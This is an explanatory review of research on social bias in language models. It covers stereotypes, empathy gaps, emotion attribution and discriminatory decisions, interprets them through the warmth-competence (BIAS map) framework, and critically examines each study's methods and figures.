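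The added sentence is also artificial. People usually mention things because they are relevant, so a reader might wonder why a post about loneliness opens with "I'm an immigrant." That can't be the whole explanation, because the sentences for students and white people were just as abrupt and their figures were low. Still, many people reveal their identity through a name or a passing detail rather than by stating it. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues point out in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* that research on generated text has mostly named the identity in the prompt, as this experiment did.

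#### Is this pity?

Goel and colleagues call this pattern "compassionate othering", a term from research on how medical students wrote about refugee patients. The model's response is sympathetic, but it treats the writer as a representative of a group with known troubles and replaces the writer's own explanation with the model's.

They cite the BIAS map, and in one respect the replies do fit pity better than contempt. Some blame prejudice or immigration status rather than the person who wrote to the model.

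Pity also involves lowered regard, but the evidence for that here is thin. The researchers did not measure whether the replies treated marginalised writers as less capable. Replies that override a writer's account of their own life could be a sign of it, but an unsupported explanation may still be correct, and some writers might feel understood. As the researchers stress, discrimination does harm mental health.

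The pattern across groups does not fit the theory well either. Disabled people are a standard example of a pitied group, yet the models blamed disability much less often than immigration. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned which groups people often write about as struggling, regardless of how warm or competent those groups are thought to be.

Within each model, the rates at which replies recognised a risk of suicide and gave crisis resources differed by less than 2 percentage points between writers with marginalised and majority identities. The models also refused both groups about equally often. Immigrants came closest to receiving sympathy without help, because the models blamed their identity most but rarely gave them a resource meant for immigrants. This may be partly because the best-known specialised crisis lines in the United States serve LGBTQ+ people.

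The researchers also tried a second set of instructions, written with a clinician, that told the models how to respond at different levels of risk. The share of replies that blamed an identity fell to 0.3% for the Reddit suicide posts and 0.8% for the self-harm posts. But for people in crisis, the instructions called for a short message directing them to human help, without general advice, so the models had little opportunity to explain anyone's distress. The replies also mentioned identity less overall, which could make them worse for someone whose distress comes from discrimination. Goel and colleagues suggest that models could instead ask whether the identity matters, but they did not test this.

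## Tests of emotion that do not ask about stereotypes

A model asked how society sees a group may give a socially approved answer or no answer. Some researchers therefore ask the model instead how strongly someone felt an emotion, what emotion a tweet expresses, or whether a sentence is comic or tragic, and vary only the group or the dialect.

Most of these experiments measure the emotions that a model attributes to a group's members, whereas the BIAS map concerns the emotions that other people feel towards the group. A model could describe Black people as angry without expressing contempt for them.

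### The empathy gap

People tend to empathise less with members of other groups than with members of their own. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, tested whether language models reproduce this gap. They gave the model an identity, such as "You are a white person", and a person's short account of an event that had made them feel an emotion, such as sadness after a string of job rejections. The prompt named that person's group and asked how strongly they felt the emotion, from 0 to 100.

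The researchers used the same 6,050 accounts for every pair of identities, so differences between pairs can't come from the events. They tested five religions, 21 nationalities, and 18 names for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The four models, which anyone can download, are old by the standards of late 2026.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were when both identities came from the same group. Hou and colleagues express this gap in standard deviations of each model's average ratings. Some models gave nearly every pair the same rating, so a large gap by this measure can be tiny in practice. The last column gives the approximate gap for race in points.

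| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion | Race gap in points (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 27 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | -0.19 | 0.8 |

All of these gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, except the religion gaps for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. But only Llama-3.1-8B has a gap that would clearly matter in practice, and Llama-3.1-70B has almost no gap.

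Llama-3.1-70B reversed the pattern for religion in five of the seven prompt versions, giving slightly lower ratings to people of its assigned religion. Three of these reversals were larger than chance would usually produce, though none exceeded about 3 points.

The gap may arise because a model gives a higher rating when the same words appear twice in the prompt. The results for race are evidence against this, because Llama-3.1-8B also gave higher ratings when the prompt used two different names for the same group, such as "a Caucasian" and "a White American". The researchers used only one name for each nationality and religion, so repetition could explain more of those gaps.

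The race gap grew to roughly 50 points when the researchers used a firmer prompt, which told Llama-3.1-8B to answer in strict accordance with its assigned identity. However, the model refused so often for some pairs that they had to drop 43% of the events. The increase suggests that the model was partly predicting how a biased person would answer. If so, the ratings are more like StereoMap's descriptions of American society than a prejudice of the model's own.

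#### Whose emotions seemed weaker

Hou and colleagues looked more closely at Llama-3.1-8B because it had the largest gaps. Among the racial identities, the model gave its highest ratings when playing a white person and its lowest when playing a Black person. The researchers suggest the model may treat white as the default, since it also gave high ratings when the prompt named no group.

Whatever identity the model had, it tended to rate Asian people's emotions as the weakest and Hispanic people's as the strongest, with "a Latina" rated highest. The researchers wonder whether that rating reflects a stereotype of women as emotional.

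The ratings for some national pairs seemed to reflect real conflicts. The model gave its lowest rating when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's emotions, and it also gave low ratings when it played a Ukrainian judging a Russian's. When it played a Buddhist, its ratings differed little between religions.

All these ratings are of emotions attributed to members of a group, but Hou and colleagues treat them as a measure of empathy because psychologists have found that people see other ethnic groups as feeling less. A low rating for Asian people could also come from a belief that they are reserved, without any lack of concern for them. The researchers did not measure warmth or competence, so the results can't show whether the groups with low ratings are the ones that people envy or despise according to the BIAS map.

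In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) found a similar result without giving the models an identity. They gave four models 300 personal accounts of emotional events and told them the user's age, gender or culture, or a combination of these. The models inferred the user's emotion and, in a separate task, wrote a reply. When told only one of these characteristics, all four models inferred the weakest emotions and wrote the least empathetic replies for users from Confucian cultures, a category that includes China and Japan.

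The replies show how the model addresses members of the group, so they are closer to a feeling towards the group than the inferred emotions are. The researchers automatically scored the replies for emotional warmth, understanding of the situation and interest in what the user had left unsaid. A low score might reflect less concern, or an attempt to suit a culture that the model associates with restraint.

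The evidence on inferred emotions is weaker. The models' answers matched the emotion the original writer had reported in only 12% to 18% of cases. Many of the differences were also small. In LLaMA-3-70B, mentioning that the user was male lowered the inferred anger by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised it by 0.003 when the prompt also mentioned other characteristics.

### Anger attributed to Black people

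A model can also attribute an emotion to people without being told their social group. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied how models detect emotion in African American Vernacular English in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. This variety of English has its own grammar, in which "She a nurse" is a complete sentence. They scored 2.7 million tweets, posted from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, for features of the dialect.

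Twelve people then labelled the emotions in a sample of 875 tweets, about half of which had many of these features. For that half, the researchers used only the labels of three African American annotators who spoke the dialect, because outsiders may mistake banter for hostility.

In tweets where annotators found no anger, SpanEmo, a popular program for recognising emotion in text, found it in 25% of those with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake about 12% of the time overall, but 2.8 times as often for dialect tweets as for the others. It also missed joy four times as often in dialect tweets. Latimer, a model based on GPT-4o-mini and trained further on more diverse writing, had a slightly lower ratio for false anger, at 2.6.

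Swearing seems to explain part of the difference. The models and the outside annotators both relied more on profanity as a cue than the dialect speakers did, including words that speakers often use without hostility. A model trained mostly on other people's labels may not have learned to tell when an insult is a joke, as dialect speakers can.

Three annotators can't represent all speakers of a dialect, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets were labeled by only one of them. These annotators also tended to see more emotion than outsiders did. That should have made the programs less likely to be counted as wrongly detecting anger in the dialect tweets, so it is unlikely to explain the main result. But it could have exaggerated the result for joy, because there were more faint signs of joy for the programs to miss.

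Across Los Angeles neighbourhoods, the programs also tended to find more anger where more residents were African American (a median correlation of 0.27). The labelled sample is better evidence that the programs make errors, because nobody checked the neighbourhood results against human judgements, and people in different neighbourhoods may tweet about different things.

Newer models show a similar pattern when the prompt names a race. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano play characters who differed in race, gender and age. Each model rated its characters' reactions to 600 news headlines on six scales, such as calm to angry and confident to confused. Of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and white characters, 82 showed more negative emotion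 in the Black characters. Both exceptions were in Claude Haiku 4.5's responses to headlines that the prompt described as false.

Some of the largest differences were in anger ratings. For headlines described as false, the odds of an angrier rating were about seven times as high for Black characters as for white ones in GPT-5.4 mini, and more than ten times as high in Nemotron 3 Nano.

The differences were about as large for the 558 headlines that did not concern race, immigration or policing as for the 42 that did. They therefore point to a general association between Black people and negative emotion, not just a reasonable assumption that a Black person would be more troubled by news about the police. Like the anger that models wrongly detected in tweets, this is emotion attributed to members of the group. Neither study measures emotion toward Black people, which is the kind that matters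 for the BIAS map.

### Comedy or tragedy

In *MIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring an emotion towards a group. They adapted a psychological test that infers people's attitudes from how a word or picture affects their judgement of something neutral. Their version, the Affective Attribution Test, prompts a model to think of a group and then describe an ordinary object, such as a table. The model must then quickly decide whether its description is more "comedy" or "tragedy".

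The researchers calculated how often each of eight models chose comedy after thinking of an advantaged group and tragedy after thinking of a disadvantaged one. They treat a high figure on either measure as a sign of bias. But a model that always chose comedy would score 100% on the first measure while treating every group alike. Comparing how often each model chose comedy for the two kinds of group is more informative.

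| Model | Comedy after an advantaged group | Comedy after a disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5% | 21.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 chose comedy more often for advantaged groups, by 8 and 5 percentage points. The other models chose it more often for disadvantaged groups, by about 1 point or less. The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are identical, including those for tragedy and neutral answers, so one set is probably a copying error.

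These averages could hide differences between particular groups. Li and colleagues report that several models responded with tragedy more often for people with disabilities, excess weight or mental illness, and with comedy or a neutral answer more often for Asian people, young people and Americans.

The result for mental illness is hard to interpret because the test represented this group with the words "Depression", "Schizophrenia" and "Bipolar Disorder". A model may write a sad sentence after the word "depression" because the condition is sad, regardless of how it would write about people who have it. The test also put women in the advantaged category and men in the disadvantaged one, which makes the overall comparison harder to interpret.

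Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about the BIAS map's four emotions. Tragedy could go with pity, but also with fear or disgust, and comedy could be affectionate or mocking.

#### Splitting warmth in two

*MIST* also includes a word test, which divides warmth into sociability (being outgoing and friendly) and morality (being honest and fair). The model receives words for two groups and a list of ten traits, half of them favourable, and assigns each trait to one group. The score is

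(favourable share of the advantaged group's traits) + (unfavourable share of the disadvantaged group's traits) − 1.

If the advantaged group gets four favourable traits and one unfavourable, and the disadvantaged group gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means a preference for the disadvantaged group.

All eight models favoured advantaged groups on sociability, with average scores from 0.18 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.42 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 gave only 17 usable answers out of 1,500, too few to rule out chance. The average scores ranged from -0.01 to 0.18 for morality and from -0.25 to 0.10 for competence. Sociability and morality, the two parts of warmth, can therefore differ, and a single warmth rating would not show this.

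The sociability result may be less damaging than it sounds, because the list of unfavourable traits included "quiet", "independent" and "contemplative". The word test measures beliefs about groups, so it is not evidence about either kind of emotion. Such tests are more relevant to treatment when researchers pair them with a decision.

### From a reported emotion to punishment

The model didn't decide what should happen to anyone in any of these experiments, so they can't test the BIAS map's predicted step from emotion to treatment. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a step of this kind, but without social groups. In its game, one anonymous player divides 30 points with another while an observer watches. The observer can leave the division alone or give up some of their own 10 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero.

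The researchers ran the game with 1,017 people and thousands of simulated participants based on four models. Before deciding, each observer rated the pleasantness and intensity of their emotion. After an unfair division, the more unpleasant the emotion observers reported, the more often they punished. Accounting for the cost of punishing, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was -0.73 for o3-mini, -0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and -0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with -0.19 for people. GPT-3.5 had the weakest correlation, at -0.10.

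In a second study, Liu and colleagues removed the emotion questions to test whether they influenced punishment. Both models and people punished less often without them. The questions had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini as on people.

This shows that asking a model for an emotion can change what it does next, but the particular emotion may not matter. The question may work by drawing attention to the unfairness.

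The experiment also can't distinguish contempt from pity, since both could count as unpleasant, and punishment is the only treatment it measures. To test the BIAS map, researchers would need to tell the model each player's group, measure each emotion separately, and let the model help, attack, cooperate with or exclude the players. They could then see whether pity for an elderly player led a model both to give that player points and to leave them out of the next round.

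## Experiments in which models decide about people

Some researchers have models decide about people instead of describing them. The model might choose who gets a job, who joins an exchange programme or who takes the less pleasant of two tasks. These experiments come closer to discrimination than questionnaires do, but they do not measure emotions towards the groups, which are the middle step of the BIAS map. They can therefore test whether beliefs about a group predict decisions about its members, but not whether pity or contempt connects the two.

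### From word associations to decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that standard tests catch only blatant bias. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on such tests. When a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, the model correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers built two subtler tests and gave them to eight older models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2.

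In the first test, the model gets two group labels and a shuffled list of words, and has to write one label after each word. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences. Scored as in *MIST*'s word test, this run gets 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete stereotyping. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1.

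In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then divides two roles between them. In one prompt, the two people are Julia and Ben, a married couple, and the model decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another, they are a Black and a white job candidate, and the model decides which should apply to be an executive and which to be a secretary. If group membership made no difference, the model would choose the stereotypical division half the time.

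Across the eight models, each test found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic names for lower-status jobs. The models also made less favourable decisions about older managers and about people with disabilities or mental illness. Both tests found a preference for gay people, so the bias did not always go against the disadvantaged group. Decisions were less biased than word associations. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

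To see whether associations predicted decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 complete both tests in a single prompt. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high. If such decisions occurred half the time at a score of 0, they would occur about 73% of the time at a score of 1. The link was stronger in some categories than in others.

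This may overstate how well associations predict decisions in general. GPT-4 made each decision just after writing the word list, so the list could have influenced the decision. The two tasks also cover the same ideas. For example, a model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" then decides whether Julia should lead the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this close match may make the decisions less realistic, and recommend the word test as a first sign of where to look for discrimination.

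The results also don't separate warmth from competence. Stereotypes about science, careers and power are partly about competence, while linking "black" with unpleasant words is closer to general dislike. Without ratings of both warmth and competence for the same groups, researchers can't tell which matters more for decisions.

### Thirty-four regions of China

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) does include ratings of both warmth and competence. Its six models also chose between pairs of people who differed only in their provincial-level region of China. Most of the models gave lower competence ratings to regions they rated higher on warmth, so it should be easier than usual to see which of the two ratings the choices follow.

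Five of the study's nine tasks are predictions, although the study calls all of them decisions. In these five, the model predicts which student will do better at university, which has more potential for research, and which of two people is more likely to have a low-, middle- or high-prestige job. In the other four, the model chooses whom to send on an international exchange, whom to take as a romantic partner, whom to cooperate with on a project, and whom to trust with an important matter.

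In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. The candidates were otherwise identical and the model had to pick one, so even a slight preference could produce this result. The scores show which regions a model prefers, but not how much weight the model would give a person's region if the candidates' qualifications differed.

The study publishes both sets of scores for every region but does not report how closely the choices follow the ratings. The correlations below, for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, are calculated from those scores. With 34 regions, a correlation between about -0.34 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

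| Task | Claude Sonnet 5: competence | Claude Sonnet 5: warmth | GPT-5.4: competence | GPT-5.4: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to have a high-prestige job | 0.72 | -0.36 | 0.82 | -0.30 |
| Partner for a project | 0.67 | -0.27 | 0.67 | -0.15 |
| Person to trust | 0.44 | -0.17 | 0.59 | -0.12 |
| Romantic partner | 0.49 | -0.03 | 0.73 | -0.08 |

Regions that these models rated as more competent did better in all four tasks, but those rated as warmer did no better in any of them, even when the model was choosing a romantic partner.

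The result for project partners fits the BIAS map's rule that cooperation depends on competence. Warmth was also associated with more cooperation in the American telephone survey, but not in these models.

Ratings sometimes failed to predict a model's choices even when they measured the quality the task called for. GPT-5.4 gave its lowest trustworthiness rating, 3.0 out of 5, to both Beijing and Henan, a populous inland province. When it had to choose whom to trust with an important matter, it picked people from Beijing in 97% of their comparisons and people from Henan in 6% of theirs. Across all the regions, the correlation between its trustworthiness ratings and these choices was -0.18. For Claude Sonnet 5, the correlation was 0.28. Both correlations were too weak to rule out chance.

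The models rated some regions, such as Tibet, as warm but not competent. GPT-5.4 gave Tibet 4.0 for warmth, which is above average, and 3.1 for competence, which is among the lowest ratings. It picked the person from Tibet as a project partner in 6% of comparisons and never as a romantic partner. Claude Sonnet 5 gave Tibet similar ratings and never picked the person from Tibet as a project partner. The BIAS map predicts this kind of exclusion for people who are liked but not respected.

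StereoMap's older models gave a different account of American society, in which exclusion depended more on warmth than on competence. The two studies used different models, groups and questions, so the contrast could have several causes. But it is a reason not to infer a model's choices from its account of how society treats people.

#### Other explanations for the choices

The models' choices may follow wealth instead of rated competence. Across the six models, competence ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with a region's economic output, and the three social choices had an average correlation of 0.72 with income. A model that preferred people from richer places would produce similar results, and correlations alone can't rule this out.

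In some models, part of the pattern may reflect the order in which the study lists the regions rather than the regions themselves. Qwen3.7-Plus's choices of a project partner closely follow that order, from Beijing (97%) to Taiwan (3%). The correlation with list order is 0.95 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.25 for GPT-5.4.

One possible cause is a preference for whichever person the prompt mentions first. The researchers planned to cancel this out by running each pair in both orders, which would give each region 66 comparisons. But most of the published scores are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that each pair counted only once. If the region higher on the list always came first, a preference for the first person would look like a preference for Beijing.

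The study's overall score for work is also hard to interpret because it averages the three levels of job prestige. All six models picked the person from Henan as more likely to have a low-prestige job, such as cleaner or courier, in at least 97% of comparisons. These choices raise Henan's score for work, although few people would call them favourable treatment.

### Finding the stereotypes that could do harm

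Some stereotypes affect a model's answers without hurting anyone. *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, by Tatsuhiro Aoshima and Mitsuaki Akiyama of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, presents a method for finding those that might do harm. The method automatically identifies stereotypes in a model's decisions across many scenarios, then assesses which may lead to prejudice or discrimination (NTT, 2026).

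Aoshima and Akiyama compared nine models on 70 questions, each with two possible answers and no single correct one. They found judgements by the models that could lead to discrimination and that match concerns in earlier research and current law. They also found stereotypes in scenarios that earlier studies had not examined.

*Towards Quantifying Individual-Attribute-Based Stereotypes in LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper with the same number of models and questions, explains why such stereotypes are easy to miss. Previous studies had fitted a straight line to a model's answers and averaged the results. Suppose a model approves loans for 50-year-olds more often than for people aged 20 or 80. A straight line fitted to these answers could be flat, suggesting that age makes no difference. Averaging can also hide racial bias if a model favours a group on some questions and disfavours it on others.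 The paper proposes measuring how much the pattern of answers changes with a person's characteristics.

This approach starts from the decisions and identifies those that could do harm, which helps a developer choose what to fix before releasing a model. It does not test the BIAS map, because it does not start from warmth and competence.

Most decision experiments also concern jobs and other opportunities, so they provide little evidence about active help and attack. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan came closer to testing these by giving nine models both protective and harmful dilemmas. Over 50,400 trials, they varied characteristics such as those protected by discrimination law, alone and in combination, and found significant biases. If researchers also had each model rate the same groups on warmth, they could test whether the groups it rates as warmer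 get more protection and less harm, as the BIAS map predicts.

### Groups with no reputation

A model can also come to treat groups differently when it starts with no stereotype about them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game in which the player helps the mayor of a fictional city fill jobs. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player hires one applicant and immediately learns whether that person succeeded.

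The jobs fall into four types, one for each combination of warmth and competence. People expect a doctor to be both warm and competent, a lawyer to be competent but not especially warm, a childcare aide to be warm but not especially competent, and a janitor to be neither. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

#### Measuring segregation

To measure how far the player sorted the groups into different types of job, the researchers used entropy, which is higher when a group's jobs are more evenly spread. For each group, it is

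−Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of the group's jobs that are of a given type, and the sum runs over the four types. Entropy is 2 if the jobs are spread evenly and 0 if they are all of one type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it runs from 0 for no segregation to 2 for complete segregation.

If one group gets seven jobs of one type, two of another and one of a third, the entropy is 1.16, which gives an index of 0.84. The people who played the game also averaged 0.84. Hiring at random gives an average of 0.25, because small numbers of jobs are rarely spread perfectly evenly.

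The leading models in the study had an average index of 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. A group with nine of its ten jobs in one type and the tenth in another would have an index of only 1.53, so these two models segregated the groups almost completely.

Which group got which jobs varied between games, about as much as it did when people played, so the models were not simply associating a name like "Tufa" with doctors. The differences seem to have come from early luck. If a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, the model kept hiring Tufas as doctors and never gathered evidence that the other groups would have done just as well.

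#### What segregation costs

Segregation harms the groups that end up with the less desirable jobs, but not the player. The game gives everyone an equal chance of success, so any pattern of hiring should produce about 36 successes in 40 rounds.

The same habit also worked badly when the groups did differ. In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success, and worst at another, with a 75% chance. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a type of job only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and playing 80 rounds didn't improve their accuracy.

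Newer and larger models segregated more. Claude Sonnet 4's segregation index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that looked fairer on a standard bias test also tended to segregate more in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw firmer conclusions from past outcomes. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the trend may not hold for later models.

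#### Reducing it

Step-by-step reasoning reduced segregation only a little, and making word choices more random had little effect on most models. Instructions to be fair helped in some cases. The best remedy was to give the models the goal of a varied allocation as well as successful hires. Most models then segregated less than random hiring would. But if groups have different success rates, for example because of education, rewarding diversity can reduce the number of successful hires.

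In the game, unequal treatment comes before the stereotypes, the reverse of the order in most studies. After the human version, players rated some groups as more competent or caring than others, though nothing about the groups justified the difference. This fits the stereotype content model, in which a group's position in society shapes its stereotype. It also means that removing old stereotypes from a language model would not be enough to prevent new ones, at least when the model makes many decisions and remembers the results.

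### Models that favoured women and people of colour

Other experiments found bias in the opposite direction. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes research by Prasanna Tambe and others in which models evaluated résumés and interview transcripts. The researchers changed only names and pronouns, so the applicants had identical qualifications. The models rated women and people of colour more favourably than white men.

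This is strong evidence that stereotypes do not always carry over into decisions. Veit and colleagues found that the European employers they studied favoured native candidates, and a model that had simply learned the beliefs behind such decisions should have rated people of colour lower too.

One explanation is that developers trained models not to discriminate against these groups, and the training overcorrected. Another is that the models recognise the experimental design, since their training text probably includes many descriptions of experiments with identical résumés. The models may also have favoured applicants they perceived as warmer. The experiments didn't measure warmth or competence, so they can't show whether the models lacked the usual stereotypes or had them and compensated for them.

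A model that favours a disadvantaged group still treats people unequally, because it gives a white man with the same résumé a lower rating. Members of the favoured group also may not do well in other kinds of decision.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had models choose between two people whose backgrounds included information relevant to the decision. The Manhattan Institute (2026), the American think tank that published his report, says differences between groups shrank greatly or disappeared when he removed explicit cues such as gender or ethnicity fields. This suggests that the cues, rather than other details in the backgrounds, caused much of the difference.

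Removing the field that states a person's group does not always hide the group, because a name can reveal it too. Rozado therefore recommends concealing names where possible. He also recommends randomising the order of candidates and averaging over repeated decisions, since a model's choice can depend on whom the prompt mentions first.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how the model learns someone's group and in what it has to decide.

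| Experiment | How the model learns the group | Decision | Who tended to do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Names or group labels | Divide two roles between two people | Mostly marginalised groups |
| Regional study | The prompt states each person's region | Pick one of two otherwise identical people | Regions with low competence ratings |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels for invented groups | Fill 40 jobs and learn from each result | Different groups in different games |
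| Knowledge at Wharton | Names and pronouns | Evaluate résumés and interviews | White men |

#### One person or two

When a model evaluates people one at a time, it can give them all the same answer, so a small preference is less likely to show than when the model has to divide two roles between two people.

Bai and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 one profile at a time and asking for a yes or no. The model answered yes for women studying science 91% of the time and for women studying humanities 100% of the time. The gap was much smaller than when the model had to assign one person to each subject.

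The remaining bias was mostly in unfavourable roles. GPT-4 approved members of marginalised groups for these roles 85% of the time, compared with 59% for other people. For favourable roles, the rates were 97% and 93%. A test of favourable roles alone would have made it seem that GPT-4 treated marginalised groups well.

This may help reconcile the résumé experiments with the others. Decisions based on résumés are usually about something the applicant wants. The same models might still assign women or people of colour to unwanted jobs more often, but the résumé results can't show this.

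#### How much else the model knows

The candidates in the regional study were identical apart from their region, so the model had nothing else to base its choice on, whereas a résumé would give it much more information. In a version of Wu and colleagues' game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age lowered the stratification index by 0.43 on average. Adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70. Adding two less relevant details, hair colour and tattoo shape, lowered it by only 0.42.

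Group labels therefore seem to matter most when a model has little other information. But having more information doesn't explain why models rated women and people of colour above white men. If the models had judged only qualifications, they would have rated the groups equally.

#### How easy the bias is to recognise

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to choose Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop. When the researchers had it check its own decisions for bias, it mostly failed to find any. Training may have led models to avoid familiar forms of discrimination without changing the associations behind them.

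If so, models should do best in tests that look like discrimination tests. This would fit the contrast between the results for résumés with different names and those for choosing a workshop leader, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. A better experiment would ask the same model to decide about the same two people and vary only how obvious it is that the decision could be discriminatory.

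#### One decision or many

Testing a model on single decisions can't show what it learns from its own choices. At the start of the hiring game, a model might have no preference among the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, so it would pass any test of a single choice between them. By the fortieth round, it could be hiring nearly all its doctors from one group and nearly all its janitors from another.

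## Evidence from inside the models

Suppose a model rates disabled people as less competent and also recommends fewer of them for jobs. The low rating might cause the recommendations, or both might come from something else the model learned. Researchers can test this more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

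A model converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. It revises these lists in a series of layers and uses the final version to predict the next word. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In "the nurse said she was tired", a head might carry information from "nurse" to "she".

A linear probe is a formula that estimates something, such as how warm the model considers a group, from a hidden representation. It multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. If a representation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and a warmth probe had weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. Researchers can then "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the weights to the representation, and the model continues its computation from the altered numbers.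 In this example, adding three times the weights would change the numbers to 3.8 and 3.4 and raise the estimate to 5.

A successful probe shows that a model's internal activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing those activations changes the output. Since a large enough change in almost any direction can affect the output, a good experiment also tries random changes of the same size. Outside researchers can run these experiments only on open models, which are mostly smaller and older than the leading commercial ones.

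### Finding warmth and competence in a model

Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, looked for the two dimensions mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first needed a score for each of StereoMap's 98 groups. Instead of asking for ratings, they repeatedly asked the model which of two groups was warmer or more competent, in both orders. They turned the answers into scores with a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that the probability of choosing group A over group B is

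Φ((u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where u is a group's score, σ is how much that score varies between comparisons, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A scores 1, B scores 0 and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Comparisons can distinguish groups that receive the same rating. When the researchers asked for ratings as StereoMap did, more than a third of the groups received the same warmth score. In the three largest models they tested with step-by-step reasoning, the scores from comparisons also predicted about 90% to 98% of the choices the researchers had held back.

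The researchers then sorted the groups into four clusters and asked the model to rate emotions towards each group. Pity was highest for the warm but not competent cluster, which included housekeepers and southerners. Contempt was highest for the cluster with criminals and goths, envy for the one with CEOs and lawyers, and admiration for the one with doctors and teachers. These ratings fit the theory better than StereoMap's results, in which the older models rated pity highest for the bottom cluster. The difference may be due to the newer model or to the different way of scoring and sorting the groups.

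To find where the model stores this information, Wu, Li and Xue gave it short neutral prompts that named a group and described warmth or competence. They trained a probe on each attention head's output to predict the groups' scores. The best warmth probe ranked the groups much as the model's own comparisons had (Spearman's rho of 0.83), and the best competence probe reached 0.90. Probes on the top 1% of heads averaged 0.73 for warmth and 0.79 for competence.

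The highest figures are probably somewhat too high, because the best of thousands of heads will score well partly by luck. The researchers also don't describe testing the probes on groups left out of the training. But they did apply the probes from the 20 best heads to single words that people had rated for warmth and competence, such as words for a friendly or capable person. The probes gave higher scores to the words that people had rated higher, even though the probes had been trained only on groups.

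In this test, the warmth probes separated warm from cold words almost as widely as they separated warm from cold groups (gaps of 0.081 and 0.087). The competence probes separated words less than a third as widely as groups (0.038 and 0.125). Competence therefore seems more closely tied to particular groups, and warmth to the general meaning of words.

Wu, Li and Xue suggest this comes from the training text. Writers often mention a group's status together with its abilities, so a model can learn to associate competence with the group's name. Warmth depends more on the situation, so writers tend to state it explicitly. If they are right, a group's name alone could affect judgements of competence, which the BIAS map links to neglect.

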